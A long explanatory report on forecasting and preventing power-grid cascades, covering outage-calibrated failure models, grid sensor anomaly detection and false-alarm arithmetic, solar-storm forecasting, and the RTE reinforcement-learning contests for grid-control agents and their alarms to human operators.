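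An engineer who knows the equipment can read and correct these rules, which is hardly possible with the matrices in I³. But the rules don't represent time, so they can't model the battery in the control centre running down.

Two studies from 2026 use recorded power outages to choose the initial failures for MIIM. Graham, Webster and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks*, worked with 525,360 American outage records from 2015 to 2023. They picked four scenarios and converted the number of customers affected, *C*, into the share of substations that fail at the start, *f*:

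*f* = 0.15 + 0.20 × (ln *C* − ln *C*min) / (ln *C*max − ln *C*min)

The mildest scenario, an inland natural disaster affecting 1,451 customers, disables 16 of the 107 substations in Graham and colleagues' version of the 118-bus grid. The worst, coastal severe weather affecting 5,946 customers, disables 37. They stress that matching customer counts to disabled substations is a way to scale the scenarios, not a physical conversion.

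In the worst scenario, the network's ability to operate falls to about 60 per cent, and the loss is roughly twice that of the mildest. The worst scenario starts with 2.3 times as many failed substations, so the difference is probably due more to the formula than to the cascade. The researchers also trained a simple model to identify severe outages from the type of event, season and location. Its AUC was 0.634, and 36 per cent of the outages it marked as severe were severe, compared with 25 per cent of all the records. They used it only to help choose the scenarios.

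Ganbold and colleagues instead based the number of initial failures on the size of each region. The largest of their 21 regions, the Eastern Seaboard with 240 counties, started with ten disrupted buses on the same test grid. Smaller regions had proportionally fewer, with a minimum of one. The disrupted buses either failed outright or worked at a reduced level, depending on how severe the region's outages were.

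Three of the regions (the Eastern Seaboard, the Gulf Coast and Deep South, and the Great Lakes and Upper Midwest) account for 54.4 per cent of the total simulated impact, weighted by how persistently their counties suffered severe outages. The formula places 20 of the 41 initially disrupted buses in these regions, about half with or without the same weighting, so most of the concentration was present before the cascade began.

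The advice on what to protect also stays largely the same, although the order of priority changes. Ganbold and colleagues ranked components by how much protecting them would reduce the simulated damage, and compared this with a ranking based only on position in the network. Twelve of the top fifteen components appear in both lists, but only two have the same rank. The researchers caution that their results are not predictions for any particular utility.

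In both studies, as probably in I³'s labels, written rules alone decide which communications equipment fails after the start.

### Testing against failures in two sectors

No one appears to have tested a model from 2025 or 2026 against recorded failures in two sectors at once. Despite its title, *Capturing Infrastructure Interdependencies for Power Outages Prediction During Extreme Events*, from the US Department of Energy's research collection, covers only dependencies within the power system, and its model predicts only power outages, county by county.

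Data from one city and one storm might be enough for a useful first test, if the utility shared its outage times, the city its traffic-signal faults and a mobile company its mast failures. Researchers could then compare I³ with a simple rule that a traffic light fails when its supply fails and a mast fails when its battery runs out. If I³ did no better than the rule, the city would be better off spending its money on an accurate list of which substation supplies what.

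## Warnings before the first failure: grid sensors and space weather

I³ starts from a list of nodes that have already failed, and most other predictors also start from an outage. To warn operators earlier, a system has to find small irregularities in measurements from an intact grid or forecast the event that will damage it. Either could give operators far more time than a forecast made during a cascade. But a grid operates normally almost all the time, so even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

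### What fast sensors record

Most measurements on a control-room screen arrive every few seconds or minutes, too slowly to follow an oscillation. *Synchro-Waveform Analytics From Different Data Acquisition Systems* (Joo, 2025) compares them with those from two faster kinds of sensor.

A phasor measurement unit reports the size and phase angle of voltage and current 30 to 120 times a second. Engineers call these measurements synchrophasors because accurate clocks synchronise the units. The shared timing lets operators compare angles at places hundreds of kilometres apart. A growing angle between two regions is a sign of stress. Such an angle kept operators from reconnecting the first Swiss line before the Italian blackout.

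Waveform recorders store raw voltage and current. The ones Joo describes take 960 to 9,600 samples a second, or 16 to 160 per cycle on a 60 Hz grid, whereas a phasor measurement unit delivers one value, called a synchrophasor, every half-cycle to two cycles. The difference matters for arcing, in which current jumps through the air from a damaged or fallen conductor. Arcing slightly raises the peaks of the current wave and adds "shoulders" to it, sometimes for only a few cycles. Synchrophasors omit most of this shape, but they are sufficient for a swing that takes several seconds and produce much less data.

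### Oscillations and their damping

To identify an oscillation, software fits the measurements with a sum of swings of the form

*x*(*t*) = *A* e^(−*σt*) cos(2π*ft* + *φ*)

where *A* is the initial size of the swing, *f* its frequency, *φ* its starting phase and *σ* the rate at which it dies away. The damping ratio is *σ* / √(*σ*² + (2π*f*)²). If it is negative, the swings grow. This is curve-fitting and needs no training on past events. Some methods can also estimate damping from the small random fluctuations that are always present, so an operator can see it fall before a large swing begins.

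Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe how this applies to the blackout in western North America on 10 August 1996. The damping ratio of a slow north–south swing at 0.25 Hz fell from about 8 per cent to below 4 per cent and then to 2 per cent as two 500 kV lines tripped, the first after sagging into a tree. The swing on the lines between California and Oregon eventually grew from about 25 MW to 1,600 MW in about 70 seconds. This 64-fold increase took 17.5 swings, so each swing was about 27 per cent larger than the one before, which corresponds to a damping ratio of about −4 per cent. An alarm triggered by low damping would have come after the loss of two lines, but still earlier than one triggered by large swings, which would have left about a minute at most.

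Simulation can warn operators before any line trips. Using a model validated against the 1996 blackout, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues simulated the loss of each of the three California–Oregon lines separately. Damping was 4.8 per cent with all three in service and about 2 per cent when either of the first two was removed, but −4.1 per cent when the third was removed. An operator could therefore identify the most critical of the three lines while all were still working. California's grid operator already runs periodic stability studies using models of current conditions across the western grid. A learned detector of dangerous oscillations would have to improve on these methods, which need no examples of past blackouts.

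The cause of an oscillation is sometimes easy to find. On 6 April 2026, a 500 kV line in the eastern United States was disconnected for work on a switch while another line nearby was already out of service. Voltage and reactive power began to oscillate at 0.22 Hz over a wide area, and the oscillation died away once the 500 kV line was back in service. But a grid with well-damped oscillations can still fail in other ways, as the Iberian blackout of 2025 showed.

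### Learning what normal looks like

An anomaly detector learns the usual pattern of measurements and flags departures from it, so it might catch a kind of disturbance nobody has described in advance. Hu and Cheng (2025), in *Generative Modeling and Decision Fusion for Unknown Event Detection and Classification*, built one that trains only on normal data. Recordings of real events are scarce, and one earlier study they cite had only 32 labelled events.

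The detector takes five seconds of data from one phasor measurement unit: the three phase voltages, the current, the frequency and its rate of change. One neural network compresses the data into a short list of numbers, and another rebuilds the data from that list. Both networks are trained on normal data, so they rebuild normal measurements well and unusual ones badly. A third network learns to tell real measurements from rebuilt ones. Each five-second window gets two scores, one for the rebuilding error and one from the third network.

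Hu and Cheng tried two ways of turning the scores into an alarm. The first compares a weighted sum of the scores with a threshold. The second plots each normal training window as a point, using its two scores as coordinates, and draws the smallest convex outline around the points. A new window that falls outside the outline is an anomaly. The threshold classified 97.3 per cent of windows correctly and the outline 99.3 per cent, compared with 95.9 per cent for the best of six standard methods. However, a single odd window in the training data can stretch the outline and hide real events that fall in the added area.

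Hu and Cheng's data preparation also weakens the detector. They subtract the window's average from each voltage so that the detector works at any voltage level, but this makes a steady 435 kV look the same as a steady 400 kV and nearly hides a slow rise. Before the Iberian blackout, the voltage at Granada rose by roughly 1.4 kV in five seconds, or 0.35 per cent of the nominal 400 kV, which a detector of this design could easily have missed. Adding the voltage level as an input would be a simple fix.

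### Events found and missed

Hu and Cheng combine results over a minute and across several sensors to produce system-wide alarms. A new five-second window starts every second, so a minute contains 56 overlapping windows. For each sensor, the program finds the longest run of identical results and ignores it if it is too short. It then takes the most common result across the sensors. A separate classifier, trained on four known types of event, identifies the type. If the detector finds an anomaly but the classifier cannot match it to any of these types, the system reports an event of unknown type.

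They tested this on a mixture of real and simulated data, including one type of event that the classifier had never encountered.

| True condition | Correctly labelled by the classifier alone | Correctly labelled by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| No event | 98.0% | 100% |
| Four known types | 94.0 to 100% | 98.0 to 100% |
| Unknown type | 10.6% | 66.7% |

When the full system labelled a case "no event", it was wrong 16.7 per cent of the time. The published rates fit a test with about equal numbers of all six conditions. If so, most of the errors involved the unknown type of event. The system recognised about two-thirds of these events as new, missed about a fifth completely and mistook most of the rest for a known type. It therefore missed about 4 per cent of all events, mainly those of the unknown type, which it was designed to catch.

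The system raised no false alarms in this test, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of normal cases. With no false alarms in 200 normal minutes, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the system would have to run for about 3,000 normal minutes, or 50 hours, without a false alarm. Utilities have years of such data, so this test would be easy to run.

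The study does not measure lead time, because the detector's task was to recognise disturbances already under way. In one example, it flagged a small disturbance just before a sharp drop in voltage, and Hu and Cheng describe the disturbance as a precursor. To know whether such disturbances are useful warnings, an operator would also need to know how often nothing follows them.

A detector could instead learn from examples of approaching cascades, but these have to come from simulations. Nakas (2024), in *Online Identification of Cascading Events in Power Systems with Renewable Generation*, trained models on simulated measurements to predict whether protection equipment would start tripping and why. This is the right outcome to predict, but the models have the usual limits of training on simulated data.

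### Southern California Edison's waveform system

The utility Southern California Edison has developed a detector called AWARE (Advanced Waveform Anomaly Recognition) to monitor distribution circuits, the lower-voltage lines that carry power from substations to customers. According to T&D World's *SCE Accelerates Fault Detection with the Power of AI*, it checks the voltages and currents recorded at substations for signs of failing equipment, such as a cracked bushing (the insulator through which a conductor enters a transformer), a failing capacitor or a loose connector.

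AWARE learns the normal relationship between current and voltage, flags departures from it and compares them with a growing library of fault signatures. A waveform recorded at a substation shows that a circuit has a problem, but not always where, so the system also uses reports from customers' smart meters. In the pilot, when smart-meter data were available, it traced 80 per cent of problems to their immediate vicinity, sometimes to a specific piece of equipment.

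That figure measures how well AWARE locates problems, not how many it finds. In *Synchro-Waveform Data Analytics Architecture and Big Data Platform for Grid Operations* (2025), Valizadeh and Balestieri, who work for the utility, report "almost perfect precision" for detecting anomalies and more than 85 per cent for characterising them. They do not report recall, so the number of missed faults is unknown. The utility's manager told T&D World that AWARE identifies how soon equipment may fail, but the article gives no lead times or counts of faults found, missed or falsely reported.

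High precision is also easier to achieve for waveform anomalies than for blackouts, because switching, short faults and worn equipment often disturb distribution circuits. If an alarm counts as correct whenever the waveform was abnormal, precision can be nearly perfect even though few of the anomalies would have caused an outage. A crew deciding whether to inspect a line needs to know what share of alarms precede a failure.

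It is unclear how widely Southern California Edison uses AWARE. The utility's *New Technology Improves Grid Reliability* says AWARE is already in use at several locations, but in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New AI-enhanced tools detect electrical arcing, reduce wildfires*, a senior engineer at the utility says the utility has no automated way to process its recorder data rapidly. Both could be true if AWARE covers only a few circuits. The utility's *2025 SCE EPIC Annual Report* describes a waveform project as a small-scale demonstration due to run until mid-2027, but doesn't name AWARE in that description. The same report says that in 2025 the utility cancelled a separate project to predict how long distribution transformers would last, which it had put on hold in 2021 to consider others that might offer greater benefits.

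In *AI-Assisted Fault Detection*, the Idaho National Laboratory (INL) places the technology at readiness level 7. It has been demonstrated, and utilities make some use of it in-house, but commercial adoption is limited.

Oak Ridge is now testing its own detector on five years of the utility's data. The detector identifies seven types of fault, including arcing, which may increase the current too little to trip a circuit breaker. In an early comparison with outage records, detected disturbances correlated strongly with real events. With five years of data, researchers could also count missed outages and false alarms, and measure the time between the first alarm and each outage.

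Even a perfect detector of this kind would give only limited protection against a national blackout, since most faults on distribution circuits affect a single neighbourhood. Distribution faults threaten the wider grid mainly when an arcing conductor starts a wildfire, which can damage transmission lines or force operators to switch them off.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a detector checks the grid once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1 per cent of normal minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so there will be about 526 false alarms, or ten a week. If the year also contains two real precursors and the detector has a recall of 95 per cent, it will catch 1.9 of them on average. The share of alarms that are right is

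1.9 / (1.9 + 525.6) ≈ 0.4%

or about one in 280. Raising recall to 100 per cent would hardly change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise the share to 3.5 per cent, still only one alarm in 29.

Running a detector separately on many sensors multiplies the false alarms, so the results have to be combined in some way. At the same 0.1 per cent rate, 100 sensors would produce about 144 false alarms a day. Hu and Cheng's five-second detector misclassified 0.7 per cent of windows. If that rate applied to normal windows on a real grid, one sensor would raise about 120 false alarms a day, even without overlapping windows.

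A persistence rule raises an alarm only when several consecutive checks find something wrong. How much this helps depends on whether false alarms are independent of one another, as the table shows for the once-a-minute detector.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Precursors caught, out of two | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 526 | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| Two in a row, independent errors | 0.5 | 1.8 | 77% |
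| Two in a row, half of false alarms repeat | 263 | 1.8 | 0.7% |

The last row is probably more realistic. A faulty sensor usually stays faulty from one minute to the next, and an unusual but harmless pattern of flows may last for hours. Overlapping windows add to the repetition, because two five-second windows that start a second apart share four seconds of data.

Checking that a warning sign persists also takes time. An extra minute matters little when a connector is wearing out over weeks. But Spain's grid lost its alternating-current connection to France 81 seconds after voltage began its final rise, so a rule requiring two one-minute checks could have used up nearly all the warning time.

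Requiring several sensors to agree before raising an alarm adds almost no delay. It prevents false alarms caused by one faulty instrument, but it can also reject a real local problem. A check that compared sensors on Spain's 400 kV grid would have missed the overvoltage at Granada, which was on the 220 kV side of a transformer.

Combining several methods on the same data is less effective because bad data can cause errors in all of them. *Situational Awareness with PMUs and SCADA* (2017) describes a test of four signal-processing methods on a Texas synchrophasor network and recommends an alarm when three agree. The combination identified an event caused by sudden losses of more than 450 MW, but it could still raise false alarms or miss slow, steady changes such as rising wind generation.

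Ranking keeps all the alarms but puts the most serious first. If engineers investigated only the top alarm each week, and both real precursors ranked first in their weeks, 2 of the year's 52 investigations (about 4 per cent) would find a real problem. Investigations could be delayed by up to a week, which is acceptable for worn equipment but too slow for a fast voltage rise.

Even if only one alarm in 280 is correct, acting on every alarm is worthwhile when each response costs less than 1/280 of the loss prevented by responding to a correct one. Running an extra simulation easily meets that condition, but disconnecting customers probably does not.

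### Traffic jams as a contrast

Traffic jams also spread through a network, but they are common. When a road is blocked, drivers brake at the back of the queue, so the jam grows backwards, often at 15 to 20 km/h. At that speed, it would reach a junction five kilometres behind the blockage in 15 to 20 minutes. Sensors in the road record how many vehicles pass and how much of the time a vehicle is above them. If one sensor is occupied most of the time while the next one ahead is almost clear, there is probably a blockage between them. A model can also learn from these readings the order in which junctions usually fill up.

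If a stretch of road is congested in 5 per cent of minutes, 98 per cent of alarms will be correct from a detector with a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. On the grid, only 0.4 per cent of alarms were correct from an equally good detector, because the events it looks for are much rarer there. Rush hours also provide hundreds of real examples a year for training, but these are less useful for learning what happens when a blackout switches off the traffic lights, since jams may then start at many junctions at once.

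### How a solar storm reaches a transformer

Forecasting a trigger avoids one difficulty of anomaly detection, because the threat is known and comes from outside the grid. A solar storm begins when the Sun emits a fast stream or a large cloud of charged particles towards Earth. The particles disturb Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field produces a voltage along the ground. High-voltage transformers are usually grounded, so a long line and the transformers at its ends form a circuit through which the voltage can drive a current.

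Suppose the storm produces 2 volts per kilometre along a 300 km line, or 600 volts in total. If the circuit has a resistance of 6 ohms, a current of 100 amperes flows. That may be small compared with the line's normal load, but it changes over minutes instead of reversing many times a second, so it acts almost like direct current in a transformer. It magnetises the iron core in one direction until the core saturates during half of every cycle. The transformer then overheats, distorts the current and absorbs much more reactive power, which lowers the voltage.

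A geomagnetic storm caused the Quebec grid to collapse on 13 March 1989. Long lines carried hydroelectric power from the north of the province to the cities in the south, across rock that conducts electricity poorly. The lines depended on static compensators, which hold the voltage steady by quickly adjusting reactive power. Saturated transformers distorted the current, and protection relays disconnected seven compensators within about a minute. The voltage fell, the lines from the La Grande power stations tripped, and the rest of the grid could not make up for the lost generation. The grid collapsed about a minute and a half after the first compensator tripped, too quickly for operators to respond. About six million people lost power, most of them for around nine hours.

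### Forecasts from an hour to four days ahead

Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) presents a machine-learning system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes before a storm arrives, where damage is likely. The risk varies by location because the voltage along the ground depends on the local rock and on where the magnetic disturbance is strongest. With a regional forecast, operators could protect the most exposed lines without restricting the whole grid.

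The lead time is close to a physical limit, the time the solar wind takes to reach Earth from the spacecraft that measure it. These spacecraft are about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, toward the Sun. The wind covers that distance in 62 minutes at 400 km/s, a typical speed, and in 31 minutes at 800 km/s. The match suggests that the forecast relies on the spacecraft's measurements. If so, the most violent storms would leave less warning time, since a cloud travelling at 1,500 km/s would arrive in 17 minutes.

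Half an hour is still far more warning than Quebec's operators had. In that time, operators could cancel maintenance and return lines to service, reduce the power carried by long lines, or prepare to supply extra reactive power. In April 2025, Spain's operators instead needed to absorb reactive power.

Longer warnings have to start from observations of the Sun. *Improving Alerts of Hazardous Solar Gusts* (Stanley, 2026) reports on a model that forecasts the speed of the solar wind at Earth four days ahead. *Сонячні пориви можуть порушити роботу GPS та електромереж* (InternetUA, 2026) describes PROSWIN, a four-day forecasting model trained on 14 years of data, including hourly images of the Sun and recent wind speeds. PROSWIN gives probabilities for a range of speeds instead of a single value, and it predicted the arrival time and speed of fast streams better than the systems its developers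 compared it with.

The danger to a grid depends on the solar wind's speed and, heavily, on the direction of the magnetic field it carries, which is hard to know until the wind reaches the spacecraft. A four-day forecast could therefore help a utility decide whether to postpone maintenance, but decisions about particular lines would wait until the last hour before the wind reaches Earth.

Severe storms are rare, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Fourteen years of hourly data contain more than 120,000 records but cover little more than one 11-year solar cycle, so they include few extreme storms. A small average error would therefore be weak evidence that a model predicts such storms well. A more useful test would count the severe local disturbances the model predicted, the ones it missed and its false alarms, and compare these counts with those of the physics-based models that forecasters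 already use.

Utilities can also make their grids less sensitive to geomagnetic storms, which helps even if the forecast is wrong. After 1989, Hydro-Québec changed the protection settings on its compensators so that distorted currents would not disconnect them so easily, and added capacitors to its long lines to block the storm-driven current.

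## Learning to Run a Power Network: a contest in preventing overloads

An operator who receives a warning still has to choose a remedy. From 2019 to 2023, the French transmission operator RTE led a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants wrote programs, called agents, to choose remedies automatically. The agents had to keep a simulated grid running through maintenance, line failures and attacks. They scored points for preventing cascades and did not have to predict them.

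### The task

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the edition held with the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Each run covers one week in 2,016 steps of five minutes. At every step, the agent receives the complete state of the grid, including the flow on each line, the generation and demand at each substation, and how long any disconnected line has been out. It can then do nothing, switch a line in or out, rearrange the connections inside a substation, or redispatch generators. RTE's open-source software, Grid2Op, then computes the new flows with a full alternating-current calculation.

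A line trips if it stays overloaded for too long, such as 15 minutes. The run ends as soon as any customers lose power. An agent therefore cannot disconnect some customers to save the rest, a step that might have limited the Ohio cascade of 2003.

The final score is the average over 24 test weeks. An agent gets 0 for a week if it does no better than an agent that never acts, 80 if it keeps the grid running to the end, and up to 100 if it also reduces operating costs. A blackout at the very start scores −100. No agent earned points for lower costs, so 80 was the practical maximum.

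van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, trace how the contests became harder:

| Edition | Substations | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Switching only |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance |
| NeurIPS 2020 | 36 or 118 | Redispatch, with attacks on lines (36) or varying shares of renewable power (118) |
| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator |
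| 2022 | 118 | Batteries, and penalties for using fossil fuels |
| 2023 | 118 | Alerts about line losses the agent could not handle |

### Relieving a line by splitting a substation

Suppose a power station has two generators, each producing 90 MW, and two lines to a city, each rated at 100 MW. The generators and lines all connect to the same busbar, the conductor that joins the equipment in a substation. Line 2 is longer and has twice the impedance of line 1, so line 1 carries 120 MW and line 2 carries 60 MW. Line 1 is overloaded, and if it trips, line 2 will have to carry all 180 MW and will trip too.

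If the station has a second busbar, an operator can move one generator and line 2 onto it. Each generator then feeds its own line, so each line carries 90 MW. The overload is gone, and the city still receives 180 MW.

Redispatch could also clear the overload, but the station would have to cut its output to 150 MW, because two-thirds of 150 is 100. A generator elsewhere would have to supply the missing 30 MW, usually at extra cost. Splitting the substation costs almost nothing, but it leaves each generator dependent on a single line.

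The right split is hard to find. With seven connections and two busbars, there are 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, or 64 if mirror images count once. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) count 55 possible actions at such a substation and more than 65,000 at some larger ones. In the NeurIPS edition, an agent had over 70,000 possible switching actions at each step, or about 4.9 billion sequences of two actions. Human operators mostly choose arrangements that have worked before.

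### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Training changes the policy to increase the expected value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward *t* steps from now and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is 1 for every step the grid survives and *γ* is 0.99. An action that clears an overload but leads to a collapse an hour later, after 12 steps, is worth about 11. One that keeps the grid running all week is worth almost 100. Nobody has to label the correct action in advance, which is helpful because engineers often don't know what it is.

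A team from the technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks of the NeurIPS edition using a simple reward for survival. The team first cut the list of actions to 1,000. A neural network assigns each a probability, and the agent simulates the most probable ones and carries out the one that leaves the line loadings safest. Fixed rules determine the rest of its behavior. Like the other leading agents, it does nothing while all lines are well below their limits, and it returns the grid to its original layout when that is safe.

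The simulator catches many of the policy's mistakes, and the ten best entries in each track all used it this way. (A learned surrogate could test more actions in the same time, and *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) reports on a separate contest to build one.) But the simulator shows only how an action would affect the grid's present state. It can't predict the next attack or change in demand, so any foresight has to come from the policy.

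The runner-up in the track with attacks, a team from Huawei, measured what each stage of training added. A search through 200 selected actions, with no learning, scored 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate this search scored about 40. Further training by reinforcement learning raised the network's score to nearly 50, only five to ten points above the original search.

### What the agents survived

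The NeurIPS scores on the 36-substation grid, where an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines, were:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Baidu | 59.3 |
| Huawei | 46.9 |
| Best agent without learning | 41.4 |
| Organisers' expert system | About 25 |
| Do nothing | 0 |

The expert system follows rules written by engineers. The best agent that used no machine learning simulated a limited set of actions. A similar program scored 49.3 on the 118-substation grid, compared with 51.1 for Baidu's. Much of the improvement over the expert system therefore came from choosing a good short list of actions and testing them.

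Nine of the 24 weeks with attacks were not completed by any agent, nor were 7 of the 24 weeks on the larger grid. Marot and colleagues examined why agents had failed in the nine weeks with attacks. Four of the weeks seemed solvable by switching alone and three by switching combined with redispatch. The other two looked nearly impossible without measures that were unavailable in the contest, such as load shedding.

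Training against the opponent's attacks made a large difference. An agent from the spring edition, also from Baidu, had trained without attacks and scored 58 in a test without them but only 19 in a test with them. The later winner, which had trained against attacks, scored 71 and 61 in the same two tests, so this training helped even when there were no attacks.

The winning agent showed both strengths and weaknesses during one December week. After an attack disconnected a very-high-voltage line at six in the morning, the agent made 20 changes in four hours, some in coordinated sequences of three to five. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman because operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. The agent then failed after another attack, which they think a human could probably have handled.

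Marot, Donnot and colleagues report in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) that the two best agents in the 2021 edition of the contest each completed 16 of 24 weeks. In a separate experiment with 24 month-long scenarios, neither a do-nothing agent nor an expert agent that relied heavily on simulation completed any. These results are only loosely comparable, because an agent has about four times as long to fail in a month as in a week.

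The winners of the 2022 edition combined switching with redispatch. According to *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), their agent had a survival rate of 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for redispatch alone, and spent 60 per cent less on redispatch.

### Warning the operator before a failure

An agent that fails in a third of its weeks could still be useful if it warned the operator in time to take over. In the 2021 contest, agents were therefore asked to raise an alarm before they failed and to name which of three areas of the grid was in trouble.

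An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, with 35 minutes as the ideal. A later alarm would leave an operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. Agents could not raise alarms constantly because each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day.

A week without a failure earned 100 points for alarms, and a failure without a valid alarm cost 200. If the alarm came *t* minutes before the failure, the score was

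100 × (1 − ((*t* − 35) / 25)²) × *a*

where *a* is 1 for the right area and two-thirds for a wrong one. (Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but only the squared version reproduces the scores they list.) An alarm 45 minutes ahead that names the wrong area, for example, earns 84 × 2/3 = 56 points. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the rest came from running the grid.

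The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, for an alarm score of 52. The runner-up did so before four of eight and scored 31. An agent that also survived 16 weeks but gave no valid alarms would have scored 0.

They were much worse at locating the danger. The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms gave the right area. Random guessing would have been right about three times.

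The agents also raised many alarms that were not followed by a failure. The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, to warn of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, since the agent's own actions could have averted a real danger, but an operator would still have had to investigate them all.

The winner searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would clear the overload. The runner-up reacted more readily to any overload and used up its attention budget more often. In one January week, it raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid collapsed, too early to count, and had no budget left for another. In two other weeks, both agents' last alarms came at about the right time, partly because the agents had no budget left to raise later ones.

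The organisers' own experiment suggests why self-assessment is hard. They gave the same alarm rule to the do-nothing agent and the expert agent:

| Alarm rule | Do-nothing agent | Expert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if a line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 failures | 10 of 24 |
| Also simulate the loss of each line open to attack | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

A passive agent fails for simple reasons, so its failures are easy to foresee. The expert agent clears many overloads itself, so an overload is a poor sign that the agent is about to fail. Stronger agents may therefore need better alarms, even though they fail less often. Marot and colleagues concluded that the 2021 winners were not yet trustworthy enough, and suggested learning the alarm rule instead of writing it by hand.

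In 2023, agents in the contest had to make a more precise prediction about whether they would be unable to cope if a line failed within the next hour. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), by the software company Artelys, gives alert scores of 61, 49 and 47 for the top three entries. Artelys reports that its own agent came first overall, although the runner-up was slightly better at running the grid. Van der Sar and colleagues instead list a team from the company La Javaness as the winner and Artelys as second.

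### How the simulated grid differs from a real one

The contest grids had at most 118 substations, while real transmission grids can have thousands of nodes. Recent successes have been on even smaller grids. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) built an agent that simulates sequences of actions before choosing one, as the program AlphaZero does in board games. On a 14-substation grid, it survived an average of 98.4 per cent of a four-week run, compared with 10.5 per cent for an agent that did nothing. Zetto and colleagues got their best result with a simple reward for survival, but they conclude that reinforcement learning needs to be combined with rules from engineers.

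RTE and its partners have responded to the problem of size with a new series, the RTE7K Challenges, which uses a dataset of the whole French transmission grid, including three years of changes in its layout. According to LF Energy (2026), an open-source energy organisation, the dataset does not include the power entering and leaving the grid at each point, so the first challenge is to create realistic values. Until someone does, nobody can calculate flows on the dataset or train an agent to control them.

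Agents in the contests also receive complete and accurate information. Real measurements can be wrong or missing, as they were for parts of the Spanish system in April 2025. Zetto and colleagues found that their agent learned fastest from line loadings alone, so it may not need much of the available information, but the loadings it received were exact. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *MARL2Grid-TR* by dividing control among several agents, each of which may observe only part of the grid. They report that current methods struggle under these conditions.

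The contest also simplifies protection. van der Sar and colleagues note that its software handles voltage control and the balance between generation and demand. An agent could therefore probably switch extra lines into service, as Spain's operators did, without losing points for the rise in voltage. The basic rules also don't require the grid to be N-1 secure. The opponent gives agents some reason to make it so, but in 2021 it attacked one line at a time, chosen from ten of the grid's 59.

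The organisers designed Grid2Op so that users can replace its simulator with a more realistic one, and the 2023 contest tested whether agents could cope with such a change. Artelys reports that its agent's score fell from 66.2 to 61.7 on the more detailed simulator, then recovered to 63.3 after retraining on a few scenarios. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one agent, and the test does not replace field data.

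Wear on equipment is also uncertain. The contest limits how often an agent can switch the same component, but *RL2Grid*, written partly by staff from three grid operators, notes that engineers still debate how often switching is safe. The 2021 winner averaged 23.5 changes a week. Operators in a real control room might find it harder to accept 20 changes in four hours, as in the December scenario.

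### Keeping a human in charge

The organisers wanted to develop an assistant that communicates with operators and leaves them in control. Marot (2022), who works at RTE, said that the agents were far from perfect, that nobody would deploy them autonomously, and that operators would not trust them if someone did.

The European project AI4REALNET is developing such assistants for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about 4 million euros, and its partners include RTE and TenneT, which operates the Dutch grid and part of the German one. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes three levels of automation: full human control, joint learning by humans and AI, and full control by AI. The project has defined 12 test scenarios, 62 performance measures, and protocols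 for measuring operators' trust and workload.

Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, presents the project's software, which includes a module that predicts when an agent will fail. In February 2026, Bessa, the project's coordinator, said the partners planned to bring the components together at RTE in April.

The project also helped to fund a trial with real operators. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, tested TenneT's GridOptions tool, which recommends ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours. It uses an optimisation method to find several options and presents evidence for and against each, so the operator isn't limited to accepting or rejecting a single recommendation.

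All eight senior operators who use the tool worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help, and none failed a task. The group scored 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. Three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked for their strong performance, also rated the tool as easy to use and reported almost no workload. The trial shows that operators can use the tool, but did not measure whether it improves their decisions.

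It also left out cases in which the tool gives poor advice. These matter because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Grid operators have far more training and far more at stake than these participants, but checking a switching plan also takes effort, and an operator facing an overload may have only minutes.

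Alarms address only part of this problem, because an agent may be wrong without raising one. The 2021 winner gave no valid alarm before three of its eight failures. It could help for the agent to offer several options, if at least one is good and the operator has time to compare them.

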